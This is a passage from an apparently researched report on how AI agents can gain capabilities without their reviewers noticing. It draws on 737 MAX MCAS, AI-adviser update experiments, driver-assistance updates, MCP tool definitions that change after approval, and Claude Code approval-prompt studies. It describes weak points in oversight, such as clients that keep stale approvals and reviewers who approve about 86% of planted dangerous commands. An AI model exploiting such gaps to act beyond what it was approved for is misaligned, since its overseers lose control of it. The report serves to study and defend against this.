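Both crashes required MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its greater authority. If Boeing had made the software compare both sensors, it could have ignored the false reading that wrongly activated MCAS, and the pilots' ignorance would not have mattered on these flights. The greater authority made the faulty sensor more dangerous. Under the first design, the same fault would probably not have activated MCAS during an ordinary climb, and each movement would have been much smaller.

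It is harder to determine whether secrecy was equally necessary. The evidence from the cockpit is mixed, because one crew recovered without knowing about MCAS and another crashed after the warnings. Secrecy probably did more harm during certification, when a better-informed engineer could have demanded a second sensor or a lower limit. The JATR reviewers' opinion about the missing issue paper supports this view, but it is a judgement about what would have happened. The evidence against this view is that Boeing's engineers and the FAA's test pilots knew of the greater authority and did not prevent the aircraft from entering service.

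The alarms made the problem harder to recognize and would have burdened even a crew that knew about MCAS. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but a software error kept it from working on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

Commercial pressure helps explain why so few people heard about the change. Describing MCAS as new might have led the FAA to require simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. Even so, the House committee found it difficult to know whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

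The political disagreement is more about blame than facts. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, the committee's leading Republicans stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the underlying assumptions needed review. The Department of Transportation OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but found that the limits of that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The auditors also reached the same account as the Democratic staff of who knew about the redesign, so that account does not rest on the staff's work alone.

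The case has limits as evidence about silent expansion. Investigators studied this change because it ended in disaster, so the case cannot show how often unreported changes cause harm. MCAS also gained authority before the aircraft was approved, while an agent may gain capabilities after approval. And the expansion was only partly silent, since some FAA staff knew about it. This makes the case more useful in one respect, because it shows that an organisation can be told of a change while the people who must act on it are not. The same would happen if the calendar company told the office's IT department about its update but not the manager.

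### What changed before the aircraft returned

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. This time it kept all approvals of MCAS-related design changes in its own hands. The FAA (2020) lists the main corrections:

- MCAS uses both sensors and has safeguards against acting on a faulty one.
- It activates only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack.
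- It stops moving the stabiliser while pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.
- A separate monitor detects and shuts down wrong stabiliser commands from the flight control computers.
- The alert for disagreement between the sensors works on every aircraft.
- Pilots have eight new or revised emergency procedures and additional training.

Most of these corrections limit what the machine can do. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. It therefore dropped the four-second assumption as a safeguard rather than lengthening it. However, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, during the process to return the aircraft to service, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots respond to an MCAS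 failure.

The auditors made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. One was to create processes for manufacturers to notify the FAA of changes to their safety assessments, a form of change control also used for medical devices. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two recommendations as open. The first is to update the rule on new versions of existing aircraft to cover the addition of new technology. The second is to require the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group to formally document its approvals. The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual worked in that group.

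## Experiments in which an AI adviser is updated under its users

In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots' ignorance of MCAS coincided with a faulty sensor and several alarms, so the effect of their ignorance alone is hard to measure. An experiment can change one thing and keep the rest the same. In an early experiment of this kind, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019) let people learn when to trust an AI adviser, then replaced it with a more accurate one that made different mistakes.

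*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the paper, gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so the more accurate software may lead her to worse decisions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls the general problem "update opacity".

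### A better adviser and a lower score

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, played a game with an AI called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, Marvin judged whether an object, such as a blue square, was defective. The player could accept this judgement or press "compute", which always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

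To make money, players had to learn where Marvin went wrong. The correct labels were random, so nobody could become good at the task itself, but Marvin's errors followed a rule. For example, Marvin might misjudge every object that was both blue and square.

After 75 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the rule for its errors stayed the same. For a second group, the new version erred on only some of the objects that the old one had misjudged, such as small blue squares. For a third group, the new version also erred on objects that the old one had judged correctly. The second group's scores rose, while the third group's fell below those of players whose adviser stayed at 80%, then levelled off as players learned the new pattern.

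The game exaggerates some features of real work. Wrongly accepting the adviser's recommendation cost four times what correctly accepting it earned, and few real advisers err by a rule as simple as "blue and square". But the experiment separates accuracy from predictability, and it shows that greater accuracy can fail to make up for lower predictability.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it introduces no new errors. They measure this with a *compatibility score*, which is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

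compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose an adviser handles ten cases. The old version gets 7 right and the new one gets 8, but only 5 cases are right in both. Accuracy has risen from 70% to 80%, while compatibility is 5/7, or 0.71. This is the lowest possible score here, because 7 and 8 correct answers out of ten must overlap in at least 5 cases. The table applies the game's rewards to a player who has learned the old version's errors perfectly and hasn't noticed the update.

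| Cases | Old version | New version | What the player does | Earnings after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Right | Right | Accepts | +20 cents |
| 6–7 | Right | Wrong | Accepts | −32 cents |
| 8–10 | Wrong | Right | Computes | 0 |

Before the update, this careful player earns 28 cents on the ten cases. After it, she loses 12 cents, although she could earn 32 if she knew the new version as well as she knew the old one. A careless player who accepts everything does better after the update, going from a loss of 20 cents to breaking even.

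The harm also depends on when each person trusted the software. If a doctor never trusted it on cases 6 and 7, its new errors there would not affect her. Bansal and colleagues would call this update *locally* compatible with her mental model. An update with a score of 1 is compatible with every user's mental model.

Ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates. The researchers built models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first from 200 examples and then from 5,000. The second version always performed better overall, but it got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had got right. The lowest figure was for hospital deaths. A 25-fold increase in data is a drastic update, so revisions of a mature product may introduce fewer new errors.

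Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, *L*, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. The researchers minimise this instead:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + λ × *D*

The dissonance, *D*, equals the new model's loss on the examples that the old model got right and is zero on the rest. With λ = 2, those examples count three times as much as the others. A higher λ makes the update more compatible and eventually less accurate, though in the tests the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this encourages it to copy the old mistakes too. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, and the gains vary widely between users. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* concludes that when compatibility would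 reduce accuracy too much, users will need explanations of how the model has changed.

### Whether people notice

Players advised by Marvin lost money as soon as they trusted it wrongly. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) studied whether people notice an update when the feedback is weaker. Its 252 participants, recruited online, tried to identify portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight rounds, a face recognition model returned a ranked list of similar faces, and participants looked for the same person among them. The software picked at random between a model from 2017 and a more accurate one from 2021. From the second round on, participants had to say whether the model had changed since the previous round.

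The old model returned 378 faces on average and the new one 20, and the screen showed the number in both rounds. Even so, participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in only 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They recognised 57% of the changes but also reported a change in 62% of the comparisons where the model had stayed the same, so their reports did not indicate whether it had changed. They relied on how accurate the results seemed, and the number of faces and the waiting time made no significant difference.

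Almost every round used a new photograph, which made it harder for participants to compare the old and new models than it would be for someone who does similar work with one system every day. But Mohanty and colleagues kept asking about changes, which an ordinary user has no reason to look for. Participants did rate the new model as more accurate on average, so people can respond to an update without realising there has been one. The researchers also followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website for two weeks. These users knew the site offered two models and could switch between them, but still developed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

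### Whether telling them helps

The experiment closest to AI agents, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), compared four ways of telling people about an update. Each of the 280 participants watched a simple agent move around a grid, where it gained points for some coloured balls and lost points for others and for stepping into lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers then replaced it with one chosen from a ready-made set to fit the corrections. This happened five times, and some replacements were worse overall.

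One group only read a notice that the agent had changed, and the new version took over automatically. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. One saw both versions on the board where they had just made corrections, another on a random board, and another on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

When an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, people who saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance, even though the researchers had warned them that updates can do harm. The familiar board probably misled them because the new version often played better there. When an update helped on that board, they recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the largest-difference group.

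The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw. The people who saw the familiar board even rated it higher for showing how their corrections had changed the agent. Asking users which kind of explanation they preferred would therefore not have shown which one worked.

The experiment shows that people who know about an update can still misjudge it badly, and that a well-chosen example helps. It doesn't show whether a notice alone is better than no notice, because every group was told about the update. The group that only read the notice also could not reject an update, so its results don't measure judgement. The agent's four possible actions (move forward, turn left, turn right and pick up) stayed the same throughout.

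### Cars that change between drives

Advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) steer, brake or keep a distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. Manufacturers can update them over the air, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that a system's functions can differ from one drive to the next. Unlike Marvin, a car can gain new functions.

*Public Education on Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), a research survey for Minnesota's transport department, reports that Justin Mason and colleagues tested the effect of an update on 96 drivers in a simulator at the University of Iowa. The drivers first used adaptive cruise control, and an update then added either pedestrian detection or a traffic-jam function. Drivers who tried pedestrian detection became more confident that they understood it, while those who tried the traffic-jam function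 understood it better. Drivers' confidence did not correlate with their understanding in either case, so a manufacturer cannot tell by asking drivers whether they have understood an update. Confidence was also a poor guide to understanding among the 737-300 pilots who claimed to understand every mode.

According to the Iowa institute's own summary, which MnDOT quotes, drivers who received no training had larger gaps in understanding after the more complicated update, which changed their role by automating more, and the system became difficult to use safely. The simpler update, automatic braking, left smaller gaps. The institute then designed teaching material that explained the driver's responsibilities. The material helped with the complicated update, but with a simple one it could make drivers less confident. That may not matter much, since confidence was a poor guide to understanding.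 Toyota's safety research centre paid for the work.

Kim's 2024 dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, found that features which worked as they had in the old system helped drivers understand the new one, while inconsistent features made it harder. This agrees with the results for compatible and incompatible updates in Marvin's game. Gaspar, Carney and colleagues propose measuring how much an update changes the connections between a system's parts and its user, to decide when drivers need teaching (*A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*).

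Teaching may not be enough to change behaviour, though. In *Effects of training content and approach on drivers' understanding of and performance with advanced driver assistance systems*, Zhang and Kim confirmed that training improves drivers' knowledge, but their evidence that it improves drivers' decisions was inconclusive.

Much of the evidence from real roads comes from Tesla owners, many of them enthusiasts. In a survey for a University of Waterloo thesis, Dikmen found that most of them check several sources of information after an update, but not the owner's manual. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one driver described testing each new version on the same stretches of road, and giving up on a stretch until the next update if the car repeatedly did "something really bad" there. Another had mostly stopped using versions that seemed unsafe.

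These drivers' check for new errors is sensible, but it works only on the roads they test, much as people misjudged from the familiar board how the agent would do elsewhere. Mohanty and colleagues describe a driver who had to intervene when a Tesla swerved towards the median at high speed after an update in September 2023. Frequent updates are a problem for researchers too. The interviewers for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stopped recruiting after 17 Tesla drivers, partly because further updates would have meant that later participants were describing a different system.

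### How quickly people relearn

Marvin's players adjusted within the 75 rounds left after the update. Conditions for learning were unusually good, because Marvin, at 85% accuracy, made about eleven mistakes in those rounds, and players lost money immediately whenever they trusted one. The doctor in the example, by contrast, would wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back.

Drivers may need much longer, since an assistance system can work for months before it meets a situation it cannot handle. *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) examined how new owners' understanding of adaptive cruise control changed over their first six months with the car. It warns that people who don't understand such a system's limits might use it where its makers never meant it to work. The owners in the study were learning a new system.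 Relearning a changed one might be harder, since people who already have a working routine have less reason to question it.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked participants to estimate an AI's accuracy before and after each trial, and to choose whether to do the task themselves or delegate it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses 7,200 such trials from 240 people and tries to separate learning from inertia. Collecting estimates this way could also show how long people keep an old estimate after an AI is updated, but the first experiment did not update its AI.

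Someone who uses an AI agent may get much less feedback than any of these people. If an agent misuses a new capability once in every 1,000 actions and its user sees 50 actions a day, she would wait 20 working days, on average, for the first example. She would learn from it only if she noticed the harm.

### From advisers to agents

The update changed Marvin's mistakes but not its task. Both before and after, Marvin could only label an object defective or not, and every label went to the player. The update could therefore lower the catch rate by making errors harder to recognise, but not by keeping them from the player. By contrast, an agent that gains a capability can act in ways its reviewer has never seen, sometimes without asking her.

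The compatibility score doesn't measure this kind of growth. If the office manager's calendar tool gains the ability to send invitations and still reads every calendar correctly, the update scores a perfect 1 on the tasks she knew about. She would find no new errors in the work she checks, so she would learn even less from using the tool than Marvin's players did. The experiments on advisers therefore probably understate how long a reviewer could go without knowing that an agent has gained new abilities.

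The car studies are closer to agents in this respect, because the traffic-jam function took over part of the driver's job. But their clearest results concern what drivers understood, and a driver can watch the road while the car is driving. The studies support the limited conclusion that people need more explanation when an update changes their own role than when it adds a simple safeguard.

No published experiment appears to vary only whether reviewers know about an agent's new capability. Mohanty and colleagues didn't tell participants about the change, whereas Solomon and colleagues told all of them, and the tasks were too different to compare. A small experiment could fill this gap. Reviewers would decide whether to approve requests from an agent that gains a capability halfway through. Half of them would be told about it, and each would later receive one dangerous request that uses it.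 If knowing about the capability raised the share who recognised the danger from 30% to 60% (the invented catch rates used earlier), about 42 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A second dangerous request, using a capability the agent had from the start, would show whether the notice had made reviewers less careful about familiar risks.

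## Tool lists that change after approval

Many AI agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and other major AI companies have since adopted. MCP lets a tool's supplier change the tool at any time and does not require the agent's software to ask the user for approval again.

### How an agent gets its tools

MCP connects two programs. The *client* is the part of the agent's software that handles tools, and the *server* is the program that offers them. They exchange messages in a fixed order:

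1. The client asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server returns a *tool definition* for each one: a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format, which specifies what a request to the tool may contain.
3. The client adds the definitions to the model's context, the text that the model works from.
4. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
5. The client sends this request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

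*Tools*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers this exchange, gives the example of a weather tool whose only input is a location. The model enters "New York", and the server returns a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies.

A client can ask the user for approval between steps 4 and 5. At that point the user and the model rely on the definition, because neither normally sees the program that runs when the tool is called. The supplier writes both the definition and the program, and can change either without changing the other.

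### What the protocol requires when tools change

The current Model Context Protocol specification, released on 28 July 2026, allows a server's tool list to change over time and to depend on the credentials the agent presents. An administrator can therefore lengthen the list by giving the agent's account more access, without any update from the supplier.

Under the Model Context Protocol's subscription rules, clients have to opt in to change notices. A client opens a lasting connection and names the kinds of notice it wants, and servers may not send any other kind. When a server's tool list changes, it "SHOULD" notify the clients that asked for that kind of notice. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason.

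The notice goes to the client program rather than a person, and it indicates only that the tool list has changed. To find out what changed, the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. The specification does not require a *capability-change alert*, a message to the agent's reviewers describing what new things the agent can do.

A client that never subscribes can still detect changes by fetching the list again. The July revision requires each list to carry a suggested lifetime, which Model Context Protocol (2026) calls a freshness hint. In the weather example, the lifetime is five minutes.

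The specification also recommends that applications make clear which tools the model has, indicate when it uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations. A person should always be able to refuse. Clients should also show a request's inputs before sending it. That could have helped the office manager, because a request to send invitations would probably have listed the clients' addresses. But none of these measures is required, and none covers asking users to consent again after a tool changes.

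The people who maintain the Model Context Protocol (MCP) treat this as an open question. The charter of the MCP security group includes deciding whether changes after approval are "versioning, re-approval, or security events". A re-approval rule is unlikely before 30 March 2027, when the next version of the specification is due, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Even a new rule might take years to reach every server, because the specification sets no date for retiring older versions, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026).

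### How often tools change

Four studies from 2026 measured different kinds of change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) both followed the official MCP registry, a public directory where developers list their servers. The first compared the versions developers published since September 2025, and the second compared 120 copies of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the tools themselves across successive releases of the same servers. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated identical requests to a small set of tools and compared the answers.

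| Study | What it compared | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Registry entries of the 8,900 servers with more than one version | 51.1% |
| Kraishan | The same changes as a share of all 21,643 servers | 21.0% |
| Bharti | Registry entries of 18,748 servers over 89 days | 24.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in the first release of 515 servers, against the latest release | 54.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers from 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks, at fixed version numbers | 11.9% (7 tools) |

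Kraishan's 51% excludes the 12,743 servers that had published only one version. Including them lowers the share to 21%, close to Bharti's figure. The two figures should differ somewhat because Bharti counted a change to any part of an entry, while Kraishan counted only changes to the description, the software packages and the server's address.

Neither study shows how often tools changed, because registry entries do not contain tool definitions, and a supplier can change either without changing the other. Kraishan classes 40.6% of the servers with several versions as having changed silently, which means only that their description or address changed while their identifiers stayed the same. In most cases, the description had been reworded. More seriously, 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name, and MCP does not notify clients of such a move. Anyone who controls a server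 could also change it maliciously, but Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, and Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in the changes they saw.

Bharti has indirect evidence that servers are gaining tools. The descriptions of 861 servers mentioned how many tools each had. Over the 89 days, suppliers raised that number 248 times and lowered it 17 times, for a net gain of 2,435 tools. One server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. The suppliers' counts may be wrong, but the number of tools is clearly rising.

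Changes are also concentrated in a few servers, with 5% of servers making 61% of the changes. As a result, only 11.9% of servers changed at least once within 30 days. On a typical day, 1.465% of registry entries changed, so if each change had fallen on a random server, 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or about 36%, would have changed in that time. New servers changed most often. Kraishan found that at least half of the servers that changed at all first did so on the day they appeared, so a user who reviewed one at installation may already have been looking at an old version.

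The figure from Liu and colleagues is closer to what a reviewer needs. By the latest release, suppliers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and removed another 22.1%. The number of tools per server and the number of inputs per tool both grew. But the sample consists of published packages with about 18 versions each, so it probably overstates how much a typical server changes. Many of the modifications also changed only the wording.

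### Which changes add power

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, tried to separate the changes that give an agent more power from the rest. They compared 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026. Suppliers changed the input format of an existing tool 1,197 times between consecutive releases. In 580 of these cases every old request still worked, as it would after the calendar update. Developers call such changes backward compatible and generally treat them as safe.

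412 of the 580 changes let a tool accept something it had previously rejected. Many were harmless, such as a new way to limit the number of results. But at least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. For example, Desktop Commander, which runs commands on the user's computer, gained an input that lets the agent choose which shell interprets a command. A restriction written for one shell then no longer determined what could run, because the agent could choose another. Another server gained an input for a web address to contact.

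Two servers made most of these 76 changes, so the study shows that such changes happen but not how common they are across MCP. The same releases added 907 new tools, which suggests that agents more often gain powers through new tools.

### What current clients do

Ameur and colleagues also examined how eight products respond when an approved tool changes. They built a server that altered its file-reading tool during a session. The name and description stayed the same, but the tool was no longer restricted to one protected folder, and it gained an input for an outside web address. They ran four of the products against this server, read the source code of a fifth and relied on documentation for the other three. The table gives the results as of 30 September 2026.

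| Product | Response to the changed tool |
|---|---|
| Official MCP kits for building clients in TypeScript and Python (two products) | Sent a request that used the new input, without asking |
| Vercel AI SDK, another kit | The same by default; an optional check reports that a tool has changed |
| VS Code | Keeps the earlier approval, because it stores approvals under the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Reloads the list; its permission rules match tool names |
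| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Ask for approval by default, but their documentation does not cover changed tools |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Gave no warning, because it compared only descriptions |

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for approval again, so the office manager's experience is realistic. If she has permanently approved the calendar by name, the chance that a request to send invitations reaches her falls to zero. That chance is the first factor of the catch rate.

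An entirely new tool is less likely to go unreviewed, because an approval stored under one name does not cover another. But this protects users only if the client asks for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that approval was off by default in all 16 agent-building kits it examined, although 12 let developers add it. The paper also cites a study that found only 37.2% of client applications had a step that blocks a tool until someone approves it.

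*When Neither Side Confirms* recommends asking about every tool that its supplier has not labelled as read-only or non-destructive. This would catch many new tools, but it relies on suppliers to label their own tools correctly. The MCP specification requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### Pinning

*Pinning* is the most direct way to find out that a definition has changed. When a user approves a tool, the client runs the definition through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. The client then follows the same steps each time it loads the tool:

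1. It computes the fingerprint of the current definition.
2. It compares this with the fingerprint it stored at approval.
3. If they match, the tool works as before.
4. If they differ, the client blocks the tool, shows the user the old and new definitions and asks for approval again.

With pinning, the office manager's client would have stopped the calendar tool after the update. She would have seen that the tool now accepted a list of people to invite, and she could have refused. Pinning can improve two factors of the catch rate because it shows a reviewer the change and corrects her idea of what the tool does.

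The fingerprint has to cover the whole definition. Mcp-scan missed the change in the experiment because it fingerprinted only the description, and its developers later removed the feature. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that sits between a company's clients and its servers, also provides for comparing input formats with a stored baseline and grading each change by severity. A gateway lets one specialist check a change for the whole company, but the specialist must then tell the people who approve the agent's actions what changed. Boeing and the FAA failed to pass on this kind of information about MCAS.

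A supplier can add a digital signature to each version of a tool definition, which lets the client confirm that the definition comes from that supplier and that nobody altered it on the way. But the calendar company would have signed its new version too, so a signature alone would not have helped the manager. Ameur and colleagues describe ETDI, a 2025 proposal that combines signatures with a fresh request for approval at every new version.

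### What pinning misses

Pinning checks a tool's definition but not the program behind it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases and has a read-only mode. In version 0.22.2, one request changed the database despite that mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the same request, although the input format was the same. This update made the tool safer, but a company that reverted to the older version would reintroduce the fault, and pinning would not detect it.

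Fixing the version number does not fully solve this either. Chen and colleagues kept 16 servers at fixed versions, yet seven of the servers' 59 tools returned different answers over time. Three were weather tools with updated content, and a fourth gradually changed which pages of technical documentation it recommended. The other three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation, because they relied on another package whose version nobody had fixed. None of these changes gave an agent new powers, but an update to such a package could change more than error messages.

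A gateway can also hide changes from the client. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes SCOUT, which shows clients only two tools. One searches a company's catalogue of tools, and the other runs whatever tool the search finds. SCOUT works with ChatGPT, Claude Code, Cursor and other common clients. When the company adds a tool to the catalogue, the definitions of these two tools can stay the same. A client that pins them would not detect the addition, and a user who has permanently approved the second tool may have approved everything the company adds later. The gateway would have to pin the tools in the catalogue.

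Wider credentials, a better model and new combinations of permitted actions can also expand what an agent can do without changing any tool definition. Pinning therefore addresses only new and changed tools, which are two of the five ways an agent's action space can grow.

### Testing what a tool does

Chen and colleagues propose a system, ProbeID, that checks a tool's behaviour directly. When someone approves a tool, ProbeID sends it a set of test requests and records the answers. Before the agent later uses the tool, ProbeID repeats some of these requests and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much.

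They tried this with an agent that carried out 16 tasks using tools they had altered to return wrong values. Without the check, wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks. With the check, wrong values still reached it in 9, because two of the tools behaved normally on every test request. The agent's measured success rate was 100% either way, so a user who judged the tools by whether the agent finished its work would have seen no reason for concern.

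Testing is especially weak at detecting new powers. Sending a request to a tool makes it act, so Chen and colleagues restrict tests to tools that only read information or to isolated copies. A company cannot safely test whether a live calendar tool sends invitations by asking it to send some. The tests also compare only the tools' answers, so they would not detect a tool that returns the right calendar but also sends a copy elsewhere.

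### Choosing what to check again

A company whose agents use hundreds of servers cannot check them all every day. Since changes are so unevenly spread, it might concentrate on the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this idea by ranking servers on their changes during the first 44 or 60 days, then counting how many later changes came from the top 5%.

When the ranking used past changes to descriptions, the top 5% included only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed later. Past changes did help predict future ones. In a separate comparison, servers that had changed their description in the first half of the period had a 13.8% chance of doing so again in the second half, against 2.8% for the others. But after 44 days only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description at all, so the ranking had little information for ordering the rest.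 About half of the later description changes came from servers that had joined the registry after the ranking. Counting those servers, the top 5% included only about a tenth of the servers whose descriptions changed.

Bharti instead recommends rechecking a server whenever its description's fingerprint changes, and also checking every server on a regular schedule. In the registry, the first rule would mean about 39 checks a day, and checking all 19,000 servers once a month would add about 630 a day. These numbers apply to short registry descriptions, and live tool definitions may change more or less often.

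A check can also be out of date from the start. Bharti's own scanner had assessed 18,543 descriptions, but 747 of those assessments were of text no longer in the registry. Suppliers had changed 368 of these descriptions after the scanner assessed them. The scanner had read the other 379 from an old copy of the registry, so those assessments were already out of date when they were made. A pinning system that relies on a stored tool list could have the same problem.

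### How many questions pinning asks

Someone has to review every change that pinning detects. To reduce the number of reviews, Ameur and colleagues propose asking the user only when a tool may have gained power. Let *A* be the set of requests that the approved definition accepts, and *B* the set that the new definition accepts. An update is backward compatible if *A* ⊆ *B*, meaning that every old request still works. It allows no new requests if *B* ⊆ *A*. Under their rule, the system asks the user unless it can establish that *B* ⊆ *A*.

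It also checks default values, because changing one can change what the same request does. GitHub's server made new repositories (stores of code) public by default in version 1.3.0 and private by default in version 1.4.0. A supplier could just as easily change a default from private to public.

The table shows how often each rule would have asked for renewed approval across the 39 servers.

| Rule: ask again when | Renewed approvals over 21 months |
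|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input format changes | 1,197 |
| The tool may have gained power through its inputs | 645 |
| Some old requests may no longer work | 617 |

The last rule leads to the fewest questions, but they are about the wrong changes, since it lets through all 412 compatible updates that widened a tool. The rule from Ameur and colleagues catches these with only 28 more questions, but it ignores descriptions. If the calendar company had added sending without changing the inputs, and had mentioned it only in the description, full pinning would have alerted the manager, unlike this rule.

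Each rule would also require asking the user about the 907 new tools. The burden depends heavily on which servers someone uses. Full pinning would have prompted users 109 times about 26 official reference servers, about four times each, and 1,895 times about 13 popular servers from other suppliers, about 146 times each. At that rate, someone using one of the popular servers would have had to approve a changed tool nearly seven times a month. Of the 2,004 prompts in total, 807 would have concerned only a new title or description.

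Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that even 645 questions could lead to rubber-stamping. They have not yet tested the rule with users, so nobody knows how many questions people would consider necessary or how carefully they would read them.

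## Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It edits files on a programmer's computer and runs *shell commands*, text instructions that can do almost anything the programmer could do there, including deleting files and sending data over the internet. Until August 2026, it showed an approval prompt by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic has measured how carefully people read these prompts.

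### One dangerous command per session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

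Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, an *automated reviewer*, which is a model that checks an agent's actions before they run and can block them. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

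Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused 6, probably because commands that looked harmless to the model also looked harmless to people.

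### What the experiment measured

Every dangerous command reached a tester, and a refusal would have stopped it, so the first and last factors of the catch rate were both 1. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore the product of the other two factors, attention and recognition. The experiment cannot measure these separately, but testers are unlikely to forget during one session what a dangerous command looks like, so most of the fall from 17% to 5% probably came from declining attention. The invented values used earlier for an agent that asks about every action, 0.2 for attention and 0.6 for recognition, would give a catch rate of 12%.

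Some of the fall may reflect which testers saw the dangerous prompt late. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the prompt appeared. If it did not, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to see it after 50 prompts, and they would have read less carefully from the start.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans a week later. It did not list the commands or report how often the testers and auto mode refused safe ones, which the catch rate does not measure.

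A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully than the testers, who had nothing to lose. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obvious. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points, so the doubts are about the study's design rather than its sample size.

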